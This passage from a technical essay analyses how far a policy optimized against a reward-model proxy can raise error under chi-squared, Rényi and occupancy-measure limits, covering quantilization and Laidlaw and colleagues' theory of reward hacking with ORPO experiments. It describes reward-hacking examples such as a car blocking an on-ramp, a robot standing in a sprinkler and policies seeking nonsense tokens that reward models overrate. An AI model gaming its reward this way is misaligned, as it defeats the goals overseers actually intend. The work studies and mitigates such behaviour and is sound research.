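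No better bound is possible from σ and χ² alone. If the error takes two values, every reweighting that depends on the error is linear, as in the example of showy and plain answers. Nishiyama (2022), in *On Relations Between Tight Bounds for Symmetric f-Divergences and Binary Divergences*, notes that two-point distributions make the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins bound tight for given means and variances. For any χ², the rise equals σ√χ² if the error is some large value with probability 1/(1 + χ²) and zero otherwise, and the policy produces only answers with the large error.

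Even knowing which side the long tail is on can help a great deal. Variance counts errors far below the average as much as errors far above it, but only errors far above it let a policy raise the average by a lot. If the sign of the Pareto error is flipped, so that the reward model underrates every answer by at least one point and some by far more, the variance is the same and the bound at χ² = 100 is still 8.7. But no answer has an error above −1 and the average is −1.5, so no policy can raise the average by more than 0.5.

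### The exact worst case over a chi-squared ball

When the whole distribution of X under P is known, one can compute the largest possible average error among all policies with a given χ² or less. The argument needs one change to the shifted bound above. For any constant λ,

E_Q[X] = λ + E_P[w(X − λ)] ≤ λ + E_P[w(X − λ)₊],

where (X − λ)₊ equals X − λ when that is positive and zero otherwise. The inequality holds because w is never negative, a fact that the variance bound ignores. Cauchy–Schwarz then gives

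E_Q[X] ≤ λ + √(1 + χ²) · √(E_P[(X − λ)₊²]).

The minimum of the right side over λ is the exact worst case, because the policy with w proportional to (X − λ)₊ makes both steps equalities when E_P[w²] = 1 + χ². Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives that condition. (If the error has a maximum and χ² is large enough, the policy can put all its probability on answers with the maximum error, and the formula gives that maximum.) The worst policy never produces an answer with an error below λ, and it weights the others in proportion to how far their errors exceed λ. When no error lies below μ − σ/√χ², taking the positive part changes nothing and the formula reduces to the variance bound.

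This formula is a special case of a result in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018). Distributionally robust optimization trains a model to do well on the worst distribution within some distance of the training data, for example when a speech recognizer will meet accents that are rare in its recordings. The model's loss corresponds to the proxy error here, and the unknown population to the optimized policy. Lemma 1 of the paper covers a family of divergences that includes χ², defined with a factor of ½, so the paper's √(1 + 2ρ) is √(1 + χ²) here.

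For the Pareto error with index 3, the calculation has a closed form. When λ is at least 1, E_P[(X − λ)₊²] is simply 1/λ, and for χ² of 3 or more the worst-case average error is

3 · ((1 + χ²)/4)^(1/3).

At χ² = 100, the worst-case mean error is 8.8. This is a rise of 7.3, while the variance bound allows a rise of 8.7. The worst policy discards every answer with an error below 2.9, which is 96 percent of them. The worst case grows with the cube root of χ² and the variance bound with its square root, so the gap widens as χ² increases. A rise of 465 needs a χ² of about 15 million, whereas the variance bound shows only that it needs at least 288,000.

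The next table compares the largest possible rise, in standard deviations, for two error distributions. The last column gives the bound for Gaussian error obtained by combining KL ≤ log(1 + χ²) with the Gaussian KL bound, σ√(2·KL).

| χ² | Variance bound | Worst case, Pareto index 3 | Worst case, Gaussian | Gaussian limit through KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.67 |
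| 100 | 10 | 8.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 45 | 4.0 | 4.3 |

For Gaussian error, the variance bound is very loose at large χ². The bound through KL is smaller once χ² exceeds about 2.5, and at χ² = 10,000 it is smaller by a factor of more than 20. The KL bound is therefore the better choice for a developer who is confident that the error is light-tailed, even if training limited χ². The variance bound is useful when the tail is unknown or known to be heavy. For the Pareto error at χ² = 100, it overstates the worst case by less than a fifth.

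The exact formula is also easy to evaluate from a list of errors measured on reference answers, because it requires only minimizing a convex function of a single number, λ. The list may be too short to show the part of the tail that matters, but that is a separate, finite-sample problem.

### A rare behaviour

The bound also applies to how often something happens. Let E be an event, such as the model inserting a security hole into code it was asked to write, and let p be its probability under the reference policy. Replace X by an indicator that equals 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise. Its mean is p and its variance is p(1 − p), so the variance bound becomes

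Q(E) ≤ p + √(p(1 − p)χ²).

If the event has a probability of one in a million under P, then at χ² = 100 its probability under Q is at most about 1 percent. The rare-answer policy from the first section, which had a KL of only 0.08 nats, is the worst case.

Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities*, derive this inequality from data processing, along with similar ones for other divergences. They reduce each outcome to a yes or no, according to whether the event occurred. The divergence between the two resulting yes-or-no distributions cannot exceed the divergence between the original ones. With q = Q(E), the χ² between the yes-or-no distributions is (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)), and solving for q gives the bound. For KL the same step gives

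q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL.

Liu and colleagues show that no other comparison of the two distributions based on the event alone gives a stronger limit. Both inequalities are also exact. If a policy changes only the odds that an answer shows the behaviour, recording only whether each answer shows it loses no information about how the distributions differ, so the policy reaches the limit.

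A fair comparison needs a KL budget that matches χ² = 100. The natural choice is log 101, or about 4.6 nats, because that is the highest KL that any policy with a χ² of 100 can have. Both budgets then allow a policy that keeps only the top 1 in 101 of the reference model's answers. They treat rare behaviours very differently:

| Rate under P | Highest rate under Q at χ² = 100 | Highest rate under Q at KL = 4.6 |
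|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 32% | 75% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 38% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.03% | 25% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | 18% |

Under the χ² limit, the highest rate falls in proportion to the square root of p, so a behaviour that is a million times rarer can reach only a thousandth of the rate. Under the KL limit, the highest rate is roughly proportional to 1/log(1/p), which hardly changes over the range in the table. A behaviour too rare for any test of the reference model to reveal could therefore still appear in almost a fifth of the optimized model's answers under the KL limit. For the one-in-a-million behaviour, reaching 38 percent would require a χ² of about 146,000.

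The χ² limit is still a weak guarantee for behaviours that must never become common. A rise from one in a million to 1 percent is a ten-thousandfold increase, and if the behaviour is dangerous, 1 percent is probably far too often. To keep the rate below one in 10,000, the developer would have to hold χ² to about 0.01, which leaves almost no room to improve anything else.

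## Other moments: Hölder and Rényi bounds

A chi-squared limit gives no protection when the error is Pareto with index 1.5, because the variance is infinite, and it is far too loose when the error is Gaussian. Both faults come from the Cauchy–Schwarz step, which splits the product of density ratio and error into two second moments. Hölder's inequality allows other splits. For conjugate exponents α and q, both above 1 with 1/α + 1/q = 1, and any quantities Y and Z,

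E_P|YZ| ≤ (E_P|Y|^α)^(1/α) · (E_P|Z|^q)^(1/q).

### Two forms of the bound

Setting Y = w − 1 and Z = X − μ gives the centred form:

|E_Q[X] − E_P[X]| ≤ (E_P|w − 1|^α)^(1/α) · (E_P|X − μ|^q)^(1/q).

Ohnishi and Honorio prove this bound as a generalization of the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins inequality, and at α = 2 it is the variance bound. They call E_P|w − 1|^α a pseudo α-divergence. The Rényi divergence determines this quantity only at order 2.

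Setting Y = w and Z = X gives the Rényi form. By definition E_P[w^α] is exp((α − 1)·D_α), so

E_Q|X| ≤ exp(((α − 1)/α) · D_α) · (E_P|X|^q)^(1/q).

Since (α − 1)/α equals 1/q, the first factor is just e^(D_α/q). *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) credits the inequality to Bégin and others and states it in logarithms, which will be useful below:

q · log E_Q|X| ≤ D_α + log E_P[|X|^q].

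The Rényi form has the same defects as the uncentred chi-squared form, but it describes the policy with a single standard number. Also, because D_α never decreases as α increases, a limit on D_α at one order also holds at every lower order.

In the two-outcome example, where the reward model overrates showy answers by 3 points, the average error under Q is 1.5. The Rényi form bounds this error by 1.58 at order 2 and by 1.51 at order 3. The centred form, which bounds the rise in average error, gives the exact value of 1.2 at order 2 but a looser 1.31 at order 3. So neither a high nor a low order always gives the tighter bound.

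Keeping D_α small restricts the policy, so the developer has to optimize less, while the bound on the moment of order q is an assumption about the error, and it is weaker when q is lower. A higher α permits a lower q. Suppose a rare group of answers has probability p under P. If E_P[w^α] and E_P[|X|^q] are both moderate, then on that group w can be at most about p^(−1/α) and the error at most about p^(−1/q). The group adds p·w·X to the average error under Q, and this stays moderate because 1/α + 1/q = 1. Raising α lowers the limit on w, which leaves room for the larger errors that a lower q allows.

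### Which orders work for which tails

Suppose the error is Pareto with index a > 1. Moments of order below a are finite, so the bound is finite whenever q < a, or equivalently α > a/(a − 1). When α < a/(a − 1), no bound of any kind is possible, as a simple family of policies shows.

Let Q raise the probability of answers with error above M by a factor r, taking the needed probability evenly from the rest. These answers have probability M^(−a) under P, so they contribute r^α · M^(−a) to E_P[w^α]. Hold that contribution at a constant C. Then r = (C·M^a)^(1/α), and since errors above M average aM/(a − 1), the gained error is about

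(a/(a − 1)) · C^(1/α) · M^(1 − a(α − 1)/α).

If the exponent of M is positive, the policy can make the error arbitrarily large by moving further into the tail, without increasing E_P[w^α].

| Tail index a | Orders that limit the average error | Exponent of M at order 1.2 | At order 2 | At order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | above 1.25 | 0.17 | −1.5 | −2.75 |
| 3 | above 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.25 |
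| 2 | above 2 | 0.67 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 | above 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| 1.1 | above 11 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.18 |

The first row roughly matches the heaviest tail among the Hill estimates for Starling's scores on random tokens. As α falls to 1, the exponent rises to 1 in every row, which is consistent with KL failing for all such errors.

The zero in the row for a = 2 means that a policy with a single threshold gains the same amount of error wherever it puts the threshold. But a policy can gain more by dividing its budget among n bands of error, such as 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000. Its gain then grows as √n, without limit. The borderline order therefore also fails to bound the error, though the growth is so slow that this would matter only for errors spanning many orders of magnitude.

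The same condition follows from the tail of Q. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) computes the heaviest possible tail of a distribution within a fixed distance of a power law with index a. For a divergence of order α, that tail has index a(α − 1)/α, which is a/2 for χ². Blanchet and others found the same index for Rényi divergence in 2020. A power law has a finite mean only if its index is above 1, so a finite mean again requires α > a/(a − 1).

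An order above the threshold limits the average error of Q, but Q's error can still have a heavier tail than P's. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) shows that every divergence ball around a power-law reference, however small, contains distributions with strictly heavier power-law tails.

The policy w = 2X/3 turns the Pareto error with index 3 into a Pareto error with index 2. This raises the mean from 1.5 to 2 with a χ² of only 1/3. The policy is the linear reweighting for which the variance bound is exact, but it leaves the error with infinite variance. If a developer took this policy as the reference for a second round of training and again limited χ², that limit would not bound the mean error. The second round would need a limit of order above 2, and the order would have to rise again if that round made the tail heavier.

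### The policies that reach the limit

Equality in Hölder's inequality holds only if one factor's power is proportional to the other's, that is, |Y|^α = β|Z|^q for some constant β (*Sibson α-Mutual Information and Its Variational Representations* (2024) includes a proof outline). For a non-negative error, this means that w is proportional to X^(1/(α − 1)). Zhang and colleagues find the same power in the solution of the training problem. The policy with the highest average reward r under a limit on D_α has

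w proportional to (r − t)₊^(1/(α − 1))

for some threshold t, provided that the reward has a finite moment of order q. (If the limit is loose enough, the best policy simply produces the highest-scoring answers.) At order 1.5, the policy weights answers by the square of their excess over the threshold, at order 2 in proportion to the excess, and at order 3 by its square root.

Replacing the reward by the error gives the worst possible policy. The argument that gave the exact worst case for χ² carries over with Hölder in place of Cauchy–Schwarz:

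E_Q[X] ≤ λ + e^(D_α/q) · (E_P[(X − λ)₊^q])^(1/q),

and the smallest value of the right side over λ is the true maximum. For the Pareto error with index 3, the next table compares it with the Rényi form. The limit on D_α is log 101 in every row, which at order 2 means χ² = 100.

| Order α | Moment needed, q | Average error allowed by the Rényi form | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or lower | 3 or higher | no limit | no limit |
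| 1.6 | 2.67 | 12.9 | 11.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 17.4 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 34 | 7.8 |
| infinite | 1 | 152 | 7.0 |

As the order rises, the exact worst case falls, because the same limit on the divergence is stricter at a higher order. The Rényi bound gets looser, because it uses a lower moment of the error and so less of what is known about it. A developer who has limited the divergence at a high order can still use the bound of 12.9 from order 1.6, because the same limit also holds at lower orders.

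With a large enough budget, each exact value in the table is a constant times e^(D_α/3), and only the constant depends on the order. That constant is 1.5 at infinite order, 1.9 at order 2 and 2.5 at order 1.6, and it goes to infinity as the order approaches 1.5. For a power-law error, the tail index determines how fast the worst case grows with the budget. Once the order is well above the threshold of 1.5, raising it further improves the average only modestly.

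### Infinite order: capping the density ratio

As α goes to infinity, D_α tends to the logarithm of the largest density ratio and q tends to 1. The bound becomes

E_Q|X| ≤ (largest w) · E_P|X|.

As α goes to infinity, the bound requires only a finite mean. The exponent 1/(α − 1) in the optimal policy goes to zero, so the policy gives all answers above the threshold the same weight w and discards the rest. With w capped at 10, it draws at random from the top 10 percent of the reference model's answers.

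Jessica Taylor proposed this procedure in a paper for a 2016 workshop and called it quantilization. A 0.1-quantilizer takes a base distribution of actions, for instance actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them, and picks at random from the top tenth by expected utility. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, gives the guarantee that the expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of relying on the base distribution, and at most 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. The guarantee holds even if nobody knows which actions are costly. Taylor also showed that quantilization is optimal among strategies whose cost is low in this sense. For a cap on w, this follows because the average score is highest when the policy gives the best answers all the weight that the cap allows.

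In one of MIRI's examples, a system asked to cure cancer might lower cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness. If the base distribution gives such plans a total probability of one in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer chooses one with probability at most 1 in 10,000, however highly its faulty objective scores them.

The guarantee's usefulness depends on the base distribution. A hundredfold increase in harm is acceptable if the base distribution's harm was negligible, but may not be otherwise. Taylor found that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, and also in repeated games. Repeated games are a problem partly because the caps multiply. If an agent makes ten decisions, each with a cap of 10, a particular sequence of actions can become 10^10 times more likely.

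For a single decision, knowing more than the mean error gives a tighter guarantee for a quantilizer than this one. A quantilizer that keeps the top 1 in 101 answers has a constant density ratio on those answers, so its Rényi divergence is D_α = log 101 at every order, and therefore in every row of the table above. If the error is Pareto with index 3, a developer who knows only the mean can guarantee an average error of at most 152. For the same policy, the guarantee falls to 12.9 if the developer knows the moment of order 2.67, and to 7.0 if they know the whole distribution.

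High orders make a larger difference for rare behaviours than for average error. If an event E has probability p under P, replacing X by its indicator gives

Q(E) ≤ (p · e^(D_α))^(1/q),

which *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) states in the reverse direction, as a lower bound on p. Take a behaviour with a rate of one in a million and again set the limit to log 101. The rate can rise to about 5 percent at order 1.5, to 1 percent at order 2, to 0.2 percent at order 3 and to 0.01 percent at infinite order. The same limit on KL allowed 38 percent. Liu and colleagues sharpen these values slightly by also counting the answers that don't show the behaviour, which lowers the first from 4.7 to 4.4 percent and barely affects the others.

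### Orders close to 1

As α falls to 1, q goes to infinity, so the bounds require ever higher moments to be finite. No power-law error has finite moments of every order, but some heavy-tailed errors do, such as the one with P(X > t) = e^(−√t). A KL limit fails completely for this error, but a Rényi limit of any fixed order α > 1 works.

The guarantee may be too weak to use. At order 1.01, q is 101. For this distribution the moment of order q is the factorial of 2q, and the 101st root of 202! is about 5,700. The mean error is 2, so the bound is nearly 3,000 times too high even for a policy identical to the reference. At order 2, the bound is only about 2.4 times too high.

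In the limit itself, the bound loses all trace of the policy. The factor e^(D_α/q) tends to 1 and the root of the moment tends to the largest possible |X|, so what remains is the trivial fact that an average cannot exceed the maximum. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality is therefore not simply the order-1 member of this family. To recover it, apply the logarithmic version to e^(tX/q), with t above 0, in place of |X|:

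q · log E_Q[e^(tX/q)] ≤ D_α + log E_P[e^(tX)].

By Jensen's inequality, the left side is at least t·E_Q[X]. As α falls to 1, D_α becomes KL and the inequality becomes Donsker–Varadhan for φ = tX. The moment-generating function appears because KL penalizes large density ratios so weakly that the bound must control an exponential of the error. *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements* (2016) identifies two ways to extend Donsker–Varadhan to distributions without a moment-generating function, one using Hölder's inequality and the other using the Fenchel–Young inequality from convex duality.

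### Choosing the order after training

All the Rényi bounds hold at once for the same policy, so the smallest of them holds too. If D_α and the moments are known exactly, a developer can try many orders without penalty instead of choosing one in advance.

If the error is standard Gaussian and Q moves its mean from 0 to √20 ≈ 4.47 without changing the variance, the KL divergence is 10 nats and D_α is 10α. The first factor of the Rényi form is then e^(10/(q − 1)).

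| q | Order α | First factor | Root of the moment | Bound on the average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 22,026 | 1 | about 22,000 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 28 | 1.3 | 37 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 |

The chi-squared bound is about 5,000 times too high. With q = 20, the bound is within 5 percent of the true value without using a moment-generating function. Past q ≈ 22 it gets worse, because the moment grows faster than the first factor shrinks. So chi-squared is weak for light-tailed errors mainly because it uses only the second moment of an error whose higher moments are also small, not because it uses moments.

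A lognormal error, X = e^Z with Z standard normal under P, has finite moments of every order but no moment-generating function. If Q shifts the mean of Z from 0 to 3, the average error rises from 1.6 to 33.1. The Donsker–Varadhan bound on this average is infinite, while the Rényi bound at order 2 is 245. At order α = 4/3, the Rényi bound equals the true average of 33.1, because w is then proportional to X^(1/(α − 1)), which is the condition for equality. For a general shift of m, the bound is exact at q = 1 + m.

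Specialists in financial model risk have examined the same case with the opposite aim. They look for the worst outcome over all models near a reference model, and they want those models to include realistic alternatives with heavier tails. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, in *The joint impact of F-divergences and reference models*, judge KL and the polynomial divergences inadequate for lognormal references, because either the worst case is infinitely pessimistic or the set of models excludes too much. An earlier version of the paper, *What's in a ball?* (2015), points out that the choice of α both fits the divergence to the reference and fixes the heaviest tail that the ball admits. For a lognormal reference, any fixed order above 1 excludes every power law. A risk manager may find that too optimistic, but it benefits a developer who can keep the policy inside the ball.

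A limit at one order also holds at lower orders, so a developer who has monitored only one order can still choose among larger values of q. For the tail e^(−√t), choosing q close to half of D_α gives a bound of roughly D_α² when D_α is large, instead of one that grows exponentially. Zhang and colleagues use a different method to prove a result with the same growth. They show that if the tail is at most a constant times e^(−(t/K)^θ), the average reward can rise by at most a constant times (D_α + c)^(1/θ), plus another constant, where c depends on α and θ. They leave open how sharp these constants and exponents are.

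Unlike a check on a finished policy, a penalty used in training needs its order chosen in advance, and there is little evidence on which order to use. Zhang and colleagues avoided the collapse seen under KL by using Rényi penalties, and they tested every whole order from 2 to 10. In their second experiment, the policy searched for nonsensical token sequences that a reward model overrates, and order 4 suppressed extreme scores more than order 2 did. However, the penalty weight was fixed, so the higher order also meant a stronger penalty.

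These experiments also could not test the tail-index condition. Raising a roughly Gaussian score to the tenth power gives a very heavy tail, but all its moments are finite, so in theory any order above 1 is enough. A test would need rewards with a power-law tail and training runs at orders on both sides of a/(a − 1). Zhang and colleagues list choosing the order from data as future work. Until someone solves that problem, practitioners have to guess the tail index, and a low guess is safer. Order 3 covers every power law with an index above 1.5, while order 2 requires an index above 2.

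## From limited error to improved true reward: correlated proxies

A limit on how far the average error can rise guarantees that the true reward improves only when the proxy gain exceeds that limit, which is σ√χ² under the variance bound. The same bound limits the proxy gain to σ_U√χ², where σ_U is the standard deviation of the proxy, so no policy can meet this condition if the error varies more than the proxy. When U and V have equal standard deviations, this happens whenever their correlation is below 0.5.

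Part of the trouble is that subtracting V from U treats a point of each as worth the same, although a reward model's scores have no natural scale. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this by judging a proxy by its correlation with the true reward. They prove a lower bound on the true reward that can be positive at any correlation above zero.

### A definition of reward hacking

They call U an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with V under the reference policy is r > 0. They argue that designers choose proxies that track the goal under the behaviour they have in mind. For example, a designer who wants shorter commutes might reward a few self-driving cars for the average speed of all traffic, because faster traffic usually means shorter commutes when people drive normally. The definition allows the proxy to be arbitrarily wrong about things the reference policy rarely does.

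By their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. In the traffic example, a self-driving car can stop on an on-ramp and block everyone behind it, so highway traffic never has to slow for merging cars. Average speed rises, but the blocked drivers never finish their commutes.

The correlation requirement excludes absurd cases such as optimizing −V, where the true reward falls but −V was never a proxy for it. Skalse and others (2022) had earlier defined a proxy as unhackable only if it was equivalent to the true reward up to scaling, which real proxies never are. A drawback of using the reference policy as the threshold is that if this policy is poor, an optimized policy can be nearly as poor without counting as reward hacking.

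Learned reward models fit the definition if they are accurate on average. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the mean squared error under P is at most a fraction ε of the variance of V, then r is at least 1 − ε. The last step of their proof gives the stronger bound r ≥ √(1 − ε), so a reward model whose mean squared error is 64 percent of the variance of V has a correlation of at least 0.6.

### The lower bound

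Let u and v be the proxy and the true reward in standard units, with their averages under P subtracted and the results divided by their standard deviations under P. Then E_P[uv] = r. Split the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder:

u = r·v + e.

The remainder has mean zero under P and is uncorrelated with v, since E_P[ev] = r − r = 0. Because u has variance 1 and r·v has variance r², the remainder has variance 1 − r². By the variance bound, its average under Q is at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Solving for v gives Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues:

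E_Q[v] ≥ (1/r) · (E_Q[u] − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

The left side is the gain in true reward, in standard deviations. The remainder e is the proxy error left after rescaling V to fit U as closely as possible, so the theorem amounts to the variance bound with the best choice of units. It guarantees an improvement exactly when the standardized proxy gain E_Q[u] exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²).

The theorem requires finite variances but does not require a moment-generating function. Suppose V has variance 1, and the error is independent of V and has a Pareto distribution with index 3. Then r is about 0.76. The earlier policy, which raised the average error by 465 at a KL of 0.010, has a standardized proxy gain of about 350. Its χ² is about 10^11, so the condition requires a standardized gain of about 200,000, and the policy's gain is too small by a factor of nearly 600.

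The largest possible guarantee increases with r, despite the factor 1/r. The variance bound also limits E_Q[u] to √χ², so the guarantee is at most (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √χ². A policy that reweights answers linearly by their proxy score, w = 1 + √χ²·u, has the highest possible proxy gain, provided that the formula gives no negative probabilities. Its true gain is E_P[wv] = r√χ². At r = 0.6, the theorem guarantees 0.33√χ² and the actual gain is 0.6√χ².

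| Correlation r | Proxy gain needed, as a share of √χ² | Theorem's guarantee for linear reweighting | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.15√χ² | 0.3√χ² |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.33√χ² | 0.6√χ² |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.63√χ² | 0.9√χ² |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.87√χ² | 0.99√χ² |

### Closing the gap

The theorem is loose because it lets the remainder rise as far as χ² allows, even when the policy's entire χ² comes from raising the proxy. An elementary argument corrects this. Split the true reward instead of the proxy:

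v = r·u + √(1 − r²)·f,

where f has mean 0 and variance 1 under P and is uncorrelated with u. Bessel's inequality says that the squared components of a vector along perpendicular unit directions add up to at most its squared length. Under P, uncorrelated variables count as perpendicular. Take w − 1 as the vector. Its squared length is χ², and its components along u and f are E_Q[u] and E_Q[f]. Writing g for the proxy gain E_Q[u], we get g² + E_Q[f]² ≤ χ², and therefore

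E_Q[v] ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

For linear reweighting, g² = χ², so the second term vanishes and the bound equals the actual gain of r√χ². For any positive g, the bound is positive exactly when g² > (1 − r²)χ², which is the same condition as before. The sharper bound therefore guarantees larger improvements but doesn't cover any new policies.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses Lagrange multipliers to derive the same bound as the worst case over all true rewards that have correlation r with the proxy. For each policy, some true reward attains this worst case. So if a policy fails the condition, it does not improve at least one true reward with correlation r, and no one can prove a stronger bound from r, g and χ² alone.

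The ratio g/√χ² is the correlation under P between the density ratio w and the proxy, so the condition guarantees an improvement when the square of this correlation and r² add up to more than 1. Hard selection meets this condition only when r is very high. For example, a policy that keeps only the top 1 percent of answers by a Gaussian proxy score has a g of about 2.7 and a χ² of 99. The correlation between w and the proxy is then 0.27, and the guarantee requires r above 0.96.

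### Improvements that the bound misses

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every r there are tasks in which some policy improves both rewards and yet no policy makes their bound positive. (For every r there are also tasks in which maximizing the bound gives the best possible policy.) Their construction is easy to follow at r = 0.5 if we think of it as a model answering two kinds of prompt:

| Prompt and answer | Probability under P | V | U |
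|---|---|---|---|
| First kind, good answer | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| First kind, bad answer | 1/3 | −1 | 0 |
| Second kind, only possible answer | 1/3 | 0 | −1 |

A policy that always gives the good answer to the first kind of prompt raises the average V from 0 to 2/3. Its standardized proxy gain is 0.41, but the condition requires 0.71. The proxy's variance comes largely from the difference between the two kinds of prompt, and no policy can change which prompts users send.

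When each prompt gets a single answer, subtracting from each reward its average under P for that prompt fixes the problem. This changes no policy's gain, because the mix of prompts stays the same, and it never makes the condition harder to meet. In the example, the centred rewards are perfectly correlated, and the bound gives the exact gain of 2/3. Anyone who estimates r for a reward model should probably centre the scores this way, because otherwise a high correlation might only mean that the reward model separates easy prompts from hard ones.

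### Tasks with many steps

In most reinforcement learning tasks, a policy takes many actions in a row, and each action affects the state it faces next. Laidlaw and colleagues handle this with occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of the state and action at a random step t of a run, where t is chosen with probability (1 − γ)γ^t. The discount factor γ, often 0.99, makes later steps count for less. The average reward under this distribution is the policy's discounted return, up to a constant factor. Everything above still holds if P and Q are the occupancy measures of the two policies and w is their ratio. When the rewards depend only on the state, it also holds for the distributions of states alone.

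The usual penalty in RLHF instead compares the two policies' action probabilities in each state that the optimized policy visits and averages the result. This can miss large changes that build up over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy has a similar action distribution, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

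A counterexample in the paper shows that the true reward can fall even when the optimized and reference policies have very similar action distributions. Suppose a system can move from a good state to a bad one that it never leaves. The reference policy makes this move with probability 1 percent per step, and the optimized policy with probability 2 percent. Under the reference policy, each state accounts for 10 percent of the occupancy measure. The true reward is 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad one, and the proxy reverses these values. In the remaining 80 percent the two rewards agree, so r = 0.6. With γ = 0.99, the optimized policy lowers the good state's share to 6.7 percent and raises the bad state's share to 13.3 percent. The true reward falls by 0.066 and the proxy rises by the same amount, although the average KL between the action distributions is only about 0.0003 nats. Theorem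 5.1 gives no guarantee here, because the occupancy measures differ enough that it would require a proxy gain of 0.12.

Moving γ closer to 1 and making the switch correspondingly rarer shrinks the action divergence further while the loss stays about the same. Laidlaw and colleagues use this to prove that no penalty built from an f-divergence between action distributions (a family that includes KL and χ²) can guarantee an improvement in every task, at any scale. The proof fixes the penalty first, then chooses a task where it fails. For KL, a developer who knows the time horizon can still limit the divergence between the occupancy measures, which is at most the average action divergence divided by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, that means a penalty 100 times stronger.

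When a language model gives one answer to each prompt, the two kinds of divergence are identical if the whole answer is treated as a single action. If each token is treated as an action, the two KL divergences are still equal up to the factor 1 − γ, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of divergence to differ when developers train language models over multi-turn conversations or with tools.

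### Occupancy-regularized policy optimization

Multiplying the bound by constants that don't depend on the policy gives a training objective:

maximize E_Q[U] − λ√χ², with λ = σ_U√(1 − r²).

A better proxy needs a weaker penalty. The difficulty is that, outside simple cases, nobody can calculate an occupancy measure, so w is unknown. The algorithm that Laidlaw and colleagues propose, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), estimates w with a second network. (A method for training on preference data, odds ratio preference optimization, has the same acronym but is unrelated.) Each round of training has four steps:

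1. Run the current policy and the reference policy to collect samples from both.
2. Train a network called a discriminator to tell the two sets of state-action pairs apart. With the standard logistic loss, the best possible discriminator outputs log w.
3. Estimate χ² as the average of w − 1 over the current policy's samples.
4. Subtract λ(w − 1)/√χ² from the proxy reward of each pair, and update the policy on the adjusted rewards with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

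The adjustment in the last step comes from differentiating √χ². The penalty for visiting a pair more often is therefore proportional to the pair's current density ratio.

The algorithm needed two safeguards against extreme discriminator outputs. Laidlaw and colleagues clip the adjustment to a fixed range, because training crashed without clipping, and they discard the top and bottom 1 percent of samples when estimating χ². Making the clipping range ten times wider or narrower changed the results little. But both safeguards act on the largest density ratios, which can account for almost all of χ². For a policy like the rare-answer one in the first section, trimming could remove nearly all of χ² from the estimate. The condition of Theorem 5.1 may therefore fail even when the χ² reported during training is low.

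### Experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in five environments where optimizing the proxy without a penalty leads to reward hacking:

- In traffic control, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is a short commute. The reference policy imitates a standard model of human driving.
- In pandemic mitigation, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost. The reference policy imitates a mix of hand-written strategies and strategies that governments used against COVID-19.
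- In glucose monitoring, the policy gives insulin to a simulated patient. The proxy emphasizes the cost of insulin and the true reward measures the patient's health risk.
- In RLHF, a 70-million-parameter reward model is the proxy, and one with 8 billion parameters stands in for the true reward. The policy is a 1.4-billion-parameter language model.
- In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered.

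They trained policies with five random seeds for each setting. The next table gives each penalty's median true reward at its best coefficient. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose values are in thousands.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ², action distribution | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| χ², state occupancy | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
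| χ², state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| KL, action distribution | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| KL, state occupancy | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| KL, state-action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| None (reference policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| None (proxy only) | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| None (trained on true reward) | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

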